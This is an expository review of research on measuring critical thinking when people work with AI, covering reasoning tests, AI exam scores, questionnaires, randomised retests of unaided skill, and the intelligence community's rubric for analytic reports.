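Researchers still use the old questions. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 22 people, mostly students, on seven reasoning questions, including the best-known reflection question, about the price of a bat and a ball. People who felt that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.36). With so few people, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance.

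### Taking the test with a chatbot

All the evidence about reliability and validity comes from people working alone. If the analyst takes the Watson-Glaser with a chatbot open, her score measures how well the two perform together, and it may reflect little besides the chatbot's ability if the chatbot is good enough. The norms for unaided candidates no longer apply to that score.

Multiple-choice questions about short passages are now easy for AI. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models a complete Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the American law school entrance exam, which tests logical reasoning and reading comprehension. One of the six larger models answered all 77 questions correctly, and the other five got at least 92 per cent right. The two much smaller models scored below 60 per cent. The leading models in Ku's experiment date from 2025, and AI has improved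 since.

A high score on an old test might mean only that the questions and answers were in the model's training data. Ku avoided this by using an exam made public after all eight models had been trained. Other tests lack this protection. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could accurately recall questionnaire items, score them and adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model that has memorised a test will do better on it than on new problems of the same difficulty, so both the AI-alone baseline and the assisted score will overstate the model's usefulness.

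A chatbot that gets nearly everything right also makes the test useless for distinguishing between people. When everyone can copy the same correct answers, the real differences between people's scores shrink and error makes up more of the remaining variation, so the test becomes less reliable. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, found an early sign of this with a much weaker model. When their 246 participants solved 20 LSAT problems with ChatGPT, the standard deviation of their scores was 2.9 points, compared with 3.6 in a large group that had solved the same problems without AI.

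Testing people without AI avoids these problems, provided they do work without it. Bari and colleagues interviewed participants one to one and asked afterwards whether they had used AI on the reasoning questions. About nine in ten said they had not. Researchers would have less reason to believe such answers in an unsupervised online test.

### Judging an AI's answers to Watson-Glaser questions

Researchers can also keep a test's questions but ask people to judge answers instead of giving their own. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 15 questions of the Watson-Glaser type, three from each of its five categories. GPT-5 answered each question with a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed the conclusion but left the analysis as it was. Then 24 professionals from finance, healthcare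 and other fields read all 15 answers and said whether each was correct.

To see whether length mattered, the researchers divided the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into short, medium and long. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer was right | 71% | 81% | 80% |
| AI's answer was wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |

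Participants were much better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. They did worse than chance on the short and long wrong answers, even though the conclusion plainly contradicted the reasoning just above it. Some noticed a "switch at the end", but many trusted the steps and accepted the conclusion.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", but the evidence is thin. There were only seven wrong answers, two or three of each length, so the medium ones may have been about easier questions. The range of plausible values for wrong answers of medium length is 36 to 71 per cent, which overlaps the ranges for the other two lengths. The study also used whatever lengths GPT-5 happened to produce instead of setting them deliberately.

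The experiment also cannot show whether AI improved or damaged anyone's critical thinking, because the participants never solved the questions themselves and, as the researchers acknowledge, there was no group without AI. The scores measure how well people catch an AI contradicting itself. The existing evidence about the Watson-Glaser does not cover that skill, and even the total score would need careful interpretation, because someone who accepted every answer without looking would get 8 out of 15.

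### Questionnaires about thinking

Questionnaires are cheaper than tests and have no right answers to leak. Two of the most common measure dispositions, which Facione's panel thought were as necessary as skills. The *Actively Open-minded Thinking* scale has statements such as "People should revise their conclusions in response to relevant new information". The *Need for Cognition* scale measures how much people enjoy thinking, with statements like "I would prefer complex to simple problems". People rate how far they agree with each statement or how well it describes them, and the score is the total or average. In Lau and colleagues' sample of 376, these scales had internal consistencies of 0.85 and 0.94, as good as the best tests.

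A questionnaire can easily achieve this kind of reliability by asking similar questions several times, but that doesn't show that people who endorse open-mindedness practise it. The analyst could sincerely agree that people should look for evidence against their opinions and still base her report on a single speech.

Other questionnaires ask people directly what AI does to their thinking. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work and rated how much effort they had put into critical thinking. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), the main finding was that people with more confidence in the AI reported less effort, whereas people with more confidence in themselves continued to scrutinise its output.

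A survey like this is useful evidence of how work with AI feels, but less effort doesn't necessarily mean worse thinking. Someone who trusts a reliable tool with a routine task may be using their effort sensibly, and someone who feels they have scrutinised a draft may have missed its only serious mistake. The survey also can't show whether confidence in AI makes people think less or whether people who like to think less come to trust AI.

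Lau and colleagues developed the Critical Thinking in AI Use scale, a questionnaire specifically about using AI, and, unusually, compared people's scores with their behaviour. Respondents rate 13 statements, from 1 to 5, about checking AI output, wanting to understand how AI works and reflecting on its effects on society. The researchers built and tested the scale in six studies, the last five of which had 1,341 participants in total.

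1. The researchers wrote 90 items, adapted from three existing critical-thinking questionnaires, and cut them to 27 after experts and student judges had reviewed them.
2. A factor analysis of 270 people's answers, which looks for groups of items that people answer alike, reduced these to 13 items in three groups.
3. With 376 new participants, the three groups reappeared. Scores correlated 0.70 with a general questionnaire on critical-thinking disposition, 0.36 with need for cognition and 0.20 with open-minded thinking.
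4. Among 290 AI users, scores were almost unrelated to the desire to make a good impression (0.01). People who used AI more often scored somewhat higher (0.26).
5. Two further groups filled in the scale twice. The intraclass correlation, here the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people, was 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two.
6. The researchers gave 191 people a fact-checking task and a short writing task.

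The 0.70 in the third study is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had adapted their items from three questionnaires, including the general one. People who agree that they usually check a source's credibility will naturally agree that they check the sources of AI content.

The comparisons with behaviour are more informative. In the third study, Lau and colleagues expected people with high scores to do better on the four reflection questions, but they did no better and, if anything, slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to the reflection test, which depends on numeracy, intelligence and familiarity. That explanation fits the test's original questions better than the ones they used, which need hardly any arithmetic. It is at least as likely that people's reports of how carefully they think are a poor predictor of whether they will stop and check an easy answer.

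The sixth study tested the scale more fairly. A chatbot presented 12 statements, half of them true, some with a link to a relevant page and others with a broken link, a link to an irrelevant page or no link. Participants marked each statement "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with 6.9 percentage points more accuracy, which is less than one more statement out of 12. Scores explained 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

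Some of this may not be due to better checking. "Unsure" counted as wrong even when the chatbot had given no usable evidence, so a person who guessed would outscore one who admitted not knowing. The scale was most strongly related to accuracy on the statements without usable evidence. For statements where a relevant page was one click away, the relation was too weak to distinguish from chance, although people who scored high on the checking items alone were more accurate on them.

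In the writing task, participants reflected on AI for five minutes. Their scores on the scale explained 9 per cent of the variation in how deep they rated their own reflections, but only 3 per cent of the variation in an AI rater's scores. The questionnaire seems to measure something real, and a researcher could use it to compare the average attitudes of large groups. But it would be a poor guide to whether a particular analyst checks her AI's output.

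### Perceived and measured gains

People can also misjudge what helps them think. Ghosh and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing functions*, features that make users stop and think before they can continue. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button. The researchers then checked whether people had caught the errors in their written feedback.

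The group that did both exercises gave the highest helpfulness ratings, but the group that only looked for assumptions was the most accurate and the least likely to accept a flawed draft. Its advantage was significant only over the "what if" group, and no group differed significantly from the one that just clicked a button. Ratings of how much the exercises had made people think critically didn't differ significantly either. Choosing by helpfulness ratings would therefore have meant choosing the longest intervention, with no good evidence that it caught more errors than clicking a button.

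Ghosh and colleagues also gave all participants the open-mindedness and need-for-cognition questionnaires. Their statistical model of accuracy ranks the groups and the tasks in roughly the opposite order to the raw results, which suggests that someone reversed the coding, so the model can't be used to tell whether either questionnaire predicts who catches an AI's mistakes.

The experiment by Fernandes and colleagues permits a more direct comparison because participants estimated their own scores. Each saw 20 logical reasoning problems beside a chat window with GPT-4o and had to send at least one message about each problem. The researchers also ran the model alone 100 times. They used data on 3,543 people from an earlier study by other researchers to measure unaided performance.

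| Problems solved out of 20 | Participants' estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Gain from using ChatGPT | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The participants did better than the unaided group, slightly worse than the AI alone, and much worse than they thought they had. They overestimated the gain from using AI by less than they overestimated their score, because they also overestimated how well they would have done without help. They overestimated ChatGPT's score the most, by four correct answers. They may have based their estimates of their own scores largely on their faith in the AI, though the averages can't prove this.

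*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers a reason why this would happen. People ordinarily judge how well they are doing partly by looking at what they have produced, and a beginner's essay shows its author's inexperience. With AI, a beginner can produce work that looks expert, so they can no longer see their own weaknesses in it.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, averaging 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. A common measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones is the *area under the curve* (AUC). It is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong answer of their own, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence is useless as a guide, and 1 means it is perfect. The average was 0.62, so someone who double-checked only the answers they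 felt unsure about would have missed many of their mistakes.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores by more (a correlation of 0.21) and solved no more problems (−0.06). Fernandes and colleagues warn that these correlations are small. They repeated the experiment with 452 people, paying them for accurate self-assessment and including a group without AI, and found the same pattern.

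Other experiments suggest that the size and even the direction of the error depend on the task. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* found that in diagnostic decisions, confidence matched accuracy best among people without AI support. But in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people tended to predict lower scores on a final test than they went on to get. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.9 points on average and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Their AUCs, 0.75 and 0.70, did not differ significantly either.

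The overestimate in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment also depended on how good the AI was. GPT-4o solved about two-thirds of the problems. The best models in Ku's experiment got about 98 per cent of LSAT questions right, so a person who copied those models' answers could expect to score 19 or 20 out of 20. If that person still guessed that they had scored 16.5, they would underestimate their score by about three points, although they would be no better at judging their own reasoning.

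## Testing people again without the AI

Researchers can find out whether AI help has improved people's unaided reasoning by taking the AI away and testing them. In the strongest version of this design, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without an AI, then give everyone the same test unaided. The groups should differ at first only by chance, so a large difference on the final test probably comes from how they practised.

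### Designing a fair retest

Suppose the ministry has 200 analysts write practice reports for a month, with a randomly chosen half using an AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a protocol for similar experiments on fact-checking, and most of it applies here.

All the analysts should first take a baseline test without AI. Adjusting for baseline scores makes the final comparison more precise, and the test gives the researchers a fair way to exclude anyone who can't do the task at all.

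The final test needs new questions, because people may remember the old ones. But if the new questions are easier, everyone will seem to have improved. To avoid this, researchers can prepare two matched sets, or *parallel forms*, and have half of each group start with one set and half with the other, then switch sets for the final test. Researchers need this precaution to claim that people are better or worse than they were a month ago, but not to compare groups that take the same final test.

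Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days before the final test, and longer if the question is about a profession. A test five minutes after practice may pick up a temporary effect, such as annoyance at losing the AI. The test should also include tasks unlike the practice tasks, to show whether the skill *transfers*. For analysts who practised on export bans, another ban with similar evidence would test near transfer, and a question about interest rates that called for the same kind of checking would test far transfer. If the analysts improved only on export bans, they may have learned only about that topic.

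The measured effect of practising with AI depends on what the comparison group does. In Trattner's invented example, people who practised with AI later score 70 per cent, as do people who practised for as long without it, while people who didn't practise score 60. Practising with AI therefore adds 10 points compared with not practising, but nothing compared with ordinary practice. Most experiments make the second comparison, so when researchers report that AI "harmed" learning, they usually mean that people learned less than they would have by practising without it, though they may still have improved.

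Drop-outs can undo the randomisation. If the 20 weakest analysts in the AI group skip the final test, that group's average rises even if nobody has learned anything. Trattner therefore wants researchers to estimate the effect for everyone they assigned, including people who never used the AI or never came back, and to report how much the result depends on assumptions about the missing scores.

The experiment also has to be large enough. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations. With 100 analysts in each group, the ministry would probably detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but it would need about 400 in each for the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2.

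### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, run at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

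The researchers varied only how the classes practiced. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third set had GPT Tutor, which used the same model (OpenAI's GPT-4) with extra instructions. GPT Tutor had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was meant to give hints but not answers.

On a scale from 0 to 100, students without AI averaged 28 on the practice problems and 32 on the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by 14 points but lowered exam scores by 5, which the researchers report as a 17 per cent fall. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 36 points and left exam scores almost unchanged, with a margin of error from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. Hints therefore seem to have prevented most of the harm, but there is no sign that they taught students more than books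 did.

GPT Base solved only 51 per cent of the practice problems when Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" But its wrong answers don't seem to explain the exam results, because the harm was not much greater on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong. The researchers think the students used it as a crutch. If so, a newer model that got every problem right would not remove the harm, and students might rely on it more.

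Students with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam.

### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults learning something new for work. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how Trio works, what pieces of code do, and why some fail.

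Programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who hadn't. They finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. They saved so little time partly because some spent several minutes composing their questions. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which is probably why they became better at it.

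Shen and Tamkin's four pilots before the main experiment show how hard it is to keep a comparison group from using AI. In the first, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25 per cent, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, some of the comparison group in an online trial may be secretly using AI.

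The last pilot also shows why results from small trials need caution. With 20 people, it found a difference of 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.74 in the main experiment. Even the main experiment's 52 people are a small sample, and the quiz came right after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the difference lasted a week. The instruction to finish as fast as possible may also have discouraged people from using the assistant to learn.

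### Fractions, reading and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger trials that measured persistence as well as skill, with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first trial, 354 people worked on fractions. One group could use GPT-5, preloaded with the solutions, for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The other group never had AI. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as a sign of giving up.

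On the last three problems, people who had access to AI earlier solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

Those figures exaggerate the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve three by copying the AI's answers. These exclusions removed 26 per cent of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions.

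Liu and colleagues noticed this and ran a second trial with 667 people, in which they based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. This time the AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems correctly and the other group solved 77 per cent. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the third trial, 201 people answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. People who had used AI got 76 per cent of the final questions right and skipped 8 per cent, while the rest got 89 per cent right and skipped 1 per cent.

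Reading comprehension is closer to the analyst's work than fractions are, so the third result matters most here. But pay didn't depend on correct answers in these trials, and the final test came immediately. Some people may have been unwilling to make an effort after losing a tool that had been doing the work for them. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

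### Trials in which AI helped

Other experiments found gains on unaided tests. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students in Berlin study an economics textbook for 25 minutes. Some could also question a chatbot that drew its answers from the course material. Students with the chatbot did better on a test immediately afterwards, and the gains were largest among those who knew less beforehand and those who said they were less prone to procrastination and distraction.

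In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI tools such as ChatGPT, and about two-thirds of those allowed to use them did. A week later, the students took a new test and wrote a second essay on the same topic, with no AI or other resources. The researchers paid students $50 for attending both sessions and $5 for attending only the first, and 204 of the 211 came back.

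Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test right after the first session and 5.1 points higher a week later. Cheating may account for up to a third of the first gain, because more students in the AI group broke the rules on that test.

The second essays come closer than any of these tests to the work the analyst does. Graders scored the AI group clearly higher on style and clarity and on relevance to the question. The group also scored higher on accuracy and use of evidence, but by margins that could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes take the essays as a sign that AI improved higher-order skills as well as memory. The evidence for that is thin, since the clear gains were not in the qualities most closely tied to reasoning. The students had also just studied the essay's topic, gene editing, so knowing more about it could have improved their essays without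 improving their reasoning.

Some encouraging results don't show whether students learn more with AI than by working alone. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* reports on a trial with fewer than 200 undergraduates, who learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class. The trial did not compare the tutor with studying alone for the same amount of time. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a five-month programming course at ten Taipei high schools, where exam scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations when an algorithm chose the order of each student's problems. Both groups had the same AI tutor, so the result is evidence for personalised practice rather than for using AI.

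### Why some trials found losses and others gains

| Trial | What people practised | When they took the unaided test | Effect of AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Solving maths problems | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Solving maths problems | Same session | −0.01 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Writing code | Same session | −0.74 |
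| Liu and colleagues, second trial | Solving fractions | Same session | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, third trial | Answering reading questions | Same session | −0.42 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Studying a textbook | Same session | +0.23 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Studying a topic and writing about it | One week later | +0.27 |

In the trials with clear losses, the AI could do the task people were supposed to be practising. In the two trials with gains, people were trying to understand new material, which an AI can explain but they still have to learn themselves. Contractor and Reyes see a similar pattern in a wider set of 13 randomised experiments, where the average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The trials also differ in age group, pay and subject, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, the analyst could safely ask an AI to explain how export licences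 work, but she would lose practice if she had it check whether her evidence supports "very likely".

Differences between users within a trial seem to support the same idea. In the second fractions trial, people who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Shen and Tamkin's programmers scored 39 per cent on average if they had left all the coding to the AI and 65 per cent if they had asked it only about concepts, though these groups had only four and seven members. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who requested AI help did worse once it was removed.

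But people chose these ways of working themselves, which can make comparisons between them misleading. In the fractions trial, the 37 people who had AI but reported not using it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, while the group without AI solved 77 per cent. Both had practised in much the same way, so the 37 were probably abler or keener to begin with, though the short pretest hadn't picked this up. The people who asked for answers may have been less able or less keen than the rest.

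It is better to randomly assign how people use the AI. Fischer and colleagues expected students to learn more if they had to read alone for ten minutes before the chatbot became available. Those students did not do significantly better than the group without AI, while students who had the chatbot throughout gained 0.34 standard deviations. The difference between the two chatbot groups was only marginally significant.

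Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, found something closer to what Fischer and colleagues had expected. Their 393 participants read seven documents about water pollution and wrote an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. With 30 minutes, people who had AI from the start tended to write weaker essays than those who began without it, and afterwards they remembered less of the documents than people who never had AI. With only 10 minutes, having AI from the start led to better essays. Most participants had AI for at least part of the writing, so the essay scores mainly reflect assisted performance. The only part everyone did without AI was answering questions afterwards, which tested memory and understanding of the documents, not reasoning about a new problem.

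The type of explanation the AI gives can also matter. Trattner cites an experiment on recommending exercises in which people did better on their own after seeing *contrastive* explanations than after seeing ordinary ones. Contrastive explanations compare the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made.

### Correlations between AI use and test scores

Surveys are much easier to run than trials. Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. According to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), the scores combined self-ratings with performance tests.

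This correlation can't show that AI caused the lower scores. People may use AI more because they find careful thinking difficult, or something else, such as age, may affect both AI use and scores. Suppose AI has no effect, 100 younger people average 60 on a test, and 100 older people average 70. If 80 of the younger people and 20 of the older ones use AI heavily, heavy users will average 62 and everyone else 68. Researchers can adjust for age, but not for influences they haven't measured.

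Gerlich also reports that *cognitive offloading*, or handing mental work to a tool, statistically accounts for the link between AI use and critical thinking. This doesn't show which causes which, because the three measures could be correlated in the same way if weak critical thinkers offload more and therefore use more AI.

### The essay study with brain recordings

A widely discussed study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) did compare groups, but it is weak evidence. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, using scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG). According to *PAUSE* (2026), people using ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of this persisted when they later wrote without it, which the researchers called "cognitive debt".

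*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that last session. In their *Comment on* the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the small sample, the EEG analysis, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency, and question whether others could reproduce the analyses. Even in a large study, weaker connectivity would be poor evidence of worse reasoning, because it may only mean that the task took less effort.

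### Better decisions with weaker unaided skills

An unaided retest can make a useful tool look harmful. Suppose that after a year with AI, the analyst's score falls from 50 to 45 unaided but rises from 70 to 80 with the AI. The retest would show only the loss, although the ministry now gets better reports. Trattner recommends measuring both assisted and unaided performance, by randomly assigning who has the AI on some tasks after the practice period and later testing everyone without it. The gap between the assisted and unaided averages isn't enough by itself, because it grows whether people get better with the tool or worse without it.

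The lost 5 points matter more the more often she has to work alone or overrule the AI. Trattner cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before. This may be a loss of skill, although other things could have changed over the same period. For a patient whose doctor uses the AI, the relevant figure is the detection rate with it.

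### Changes over years

Most of these trials gave people less than an hour with an AI. A small loss could accumulate over years of daily use, or disappear as people learned when to work alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure whether people are acquiring skills but include few people, while AI companies' usage records cover many people but don't show what they learn.

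Longer studies have had to do without random assignment. Trattner describes one that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that starting to use AI raised their homework scores and lowered their closed-book exam scores. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers millions of answers on a commercial maths platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that AI could easily answer with problems it couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that students spent less time on the problems AI could easily answer and learned less from them.

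Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. They practised on a website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, and some also qualified for supervised contests that ban it. Yao argues that the supervised contests help show which programmers have acquired the skill and which have let AI replace their practice. But programmers choose whether to use AI and whether to enter contests, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from differences in who relies on it as cleanly as a randomised experiment could.

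## Rubrics for written reasoning

Most of the retests used questions with known answers, but the grain analyst produces a report. Her department can't wait for the harvest to find out whether she reasoned well, so someone has to judge the evidence and argument in it. A rubric lists criteria and describes poor and good work on each, which helps different readers judge the same things.

The US intelligence community has a rubric for just this kind of writing. In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law calling for common standards of analysis. The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued them as Intelligence Community Directive 203, and its staff check reports from across the agencies against them. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, list the nine "tradecraft"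 standards in the 2015 version. In shortened form, a report should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgements
3. distinguish information from the analyst's assumptions and judgements
4. analyse alternatives
5. show its relevance to the customer and address implications
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain how its judgements have changed, or why they haven't
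8. make accurate judgements
9. include effective visual information where appropriate.

ODNI's evaluators apply the standards with a 26-page document called the Rating Scale. It isn't public, but Tim van Gelder, who directed a laboratory for intelligence research at the University of Melbourne, has described it in detail. It gives each standard a definition, about a page of guidance and brief instructions for choosing between Poor (0), Fair (1), Good (2) and Excellent (3), except that accuracy is rated Unclear, Conditioned or Unconditioned. Those labels seem to describe how definite a report's judgments are, which a rater can see at once, rather than whether events proved them right. Two raters assess each report, explain their ratings in writing and agree on a joint evaluation, which a third rater checks.

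### Scoring one paragraph

Suppose the analyst's report contains this paragraph:

> The government will probably lift the ban before the harvest (a 65 to 75 per cent chance). It ended both earlier bans only after domestic wheat prices had fallen by a quarter. Prices have fallen by 12 per cent since March, so they now meet this condition. Our main uncertainty is the weather. A forecast of a poor harvest would lower the chance to below 40 per cent.

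A rater would probably choose Excellent on the second standard, uncertainty, because the paragraph gives a numerical range, the main thing that could go wrong and how much difference that would make.

The paragraph deserves Poor on the sixth standard, logic. A fall of 12 per cent is only about half the fall before the earlier decisions, so prices don't meet the condition, and the evidence suggests the ban will stay. The mistake is easy to miss because every sentence is clear and the word "so" is where a reader expects it.

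### Adding, weighting and setting minimums

According to van Gelder, the Rating Scale has no instructions for combining the ratings into one score. ODNI could keep the ratings separate, as a profile, but he expects managers to want a single number, and the simplest way to get one is to add the ratings. The maximum total is 24, excluding accuracy, which has no numerical rating.

If the analyst's report is Excellent on everything except logic, it gets 21. A colleague's plain, sound report that is Good on everything gets only 16. Another colleague's report, with superb reasoning but no charts, also gets 21. The table compares four ways of combining the ratings for these invented reports.

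| Method | Excellent, but fatal error in logic | Good throughout | Excellent, but no charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ratings | 21 out of 24 | 16 out of 24 | 21 out of 24 |
| Add, counting logic four times | 21 out of 33 | 22 out of 33 | 30 out of 33 |
| Multiply the ratings | 0 | 256 out of 6,561 | 0 |
| Add, but reject any report rated Poor for logic | Rejected | 16 out of 24 | 21 out of 24 |

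If logic is given more weight, the sound report overtakes the flawed one only if logic counts more than three and a half times as much as any other standard. Van Gelder adds that the right weights probably depend on the report's purpose, and that someone would have to decide them each time. Multiplying the scores lowers the total sharply for a fatal error, but it lowers the total just as much for missing charts.

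Minimum requirements suit reasoning better, because good sourcing can't make up for a conclusion that doesn't follow. Under one such rule, a report would be Excellent overall only if its logic was Excellent and everything else was at least Good. Van Gelder credits the idea of minimum requirements to Mark Burgman, one of the three researchers behind the ombudsman study.

Rubric designers still need to choose the minimums carefully. Marcoci and colleagues tried a scoring system that sets a minimum on each criterion for each of five overall categories, though they call it "weighted". Under this system, a report whose logic was only Good could reach the top category, but Poor visuals put a report in the bottom category however well its author had reasoned.

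### Overlap, box-ticking and the missing yardstick

Van Gelder thinks the Rating Scale contains a lot of accumulated wisdom but has several faults as a measure. Some standards cover too much. A report may describe its sources meticulously but leave out its methods, and the rater has to give both one rating. Other standards overlap. If an analyst weighs whether wheat prices fell because traders expect a good harvest or because the government sold its reserves, she is both analysing alternatives and arguing logically, so she could gain or lose twice for the same reasoning.

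He also worries about box-ticking. In a related experiment, 15 people used a rubric based on the directive, and raters said it encouraged them to look for superficial signs of quality. A tired rater may see the words "we assume" and give credit for separating assumptions from information, without checking whether the analyst has found the assumptions that matter.

AI help makes this problem worse because an analyst can paste the nine standards into a chatbot and ask it to add a probability range, a paragraph on alternatives and a list of assumptions.

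Analysts could learn what raters look for long before they had chatbots, because the intelligence community's basic training course is built around the standards. In 2008 Thomas Fingar, who had overseen the standards' development, said data on thousands of reports showed analysis was improving. Marcoci and colleagues ask in what sense it had improved. Higher ratings could mean that analysts were reasoning more carefully, or that they had learned to write reports that looked right to a rater.

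To find out, researchers would need an independent measure of how well reasoned the same reports were. Van Gelder's most basic objection is that no definitive measure exists. The best available substitute is the opinion of people who know a problem well.

### Rubric scores and expert judgements

Marcoci and colleagues used this substitute in two experiments. They point out that confidence in Directive 203 depends on three assumptions: that different people apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. They tested the first two.

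The reports came from the SWARM project at the University of Melbourne, where members of the research team wrote them while trying out a new online platform. Each report answered an invented intelligence problem that came with all the information needed to solve it. The team members rated each other's reports from 0 to 100 for quality of reasoning, and the researchers treated the average ratings as expert judgements. Postgraduate students in London, who had never seen the Rating Scale, then scored the reports with a simplified version of it. This version had eight criteria, because the standard about changes since earlier reports didn't apply.

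In the first experiment, 41 students read the rubric for about half an hour and scored 27 reports, with three students scoring each report. In the second, 36 other students also spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on ratings for a practice report. They then scored 13 of the 27 reports on their own.

The table shows the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports. It also shows the correlation between students' and experts' scores.

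| | Ratings added up | Minimum levels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students, no practice | 0.29 | 0 |
| Agreement between students, after practice | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with experts, no practice | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Correlation with experts, after practice | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The students in the first experiment agreed much less than they should have if the directive's standards were mere common sense, as some critics had claimed. After practice, their scores were fairly close to the experts', and Marcoci and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about the rubric as long as teams rather than individuals rate each report.

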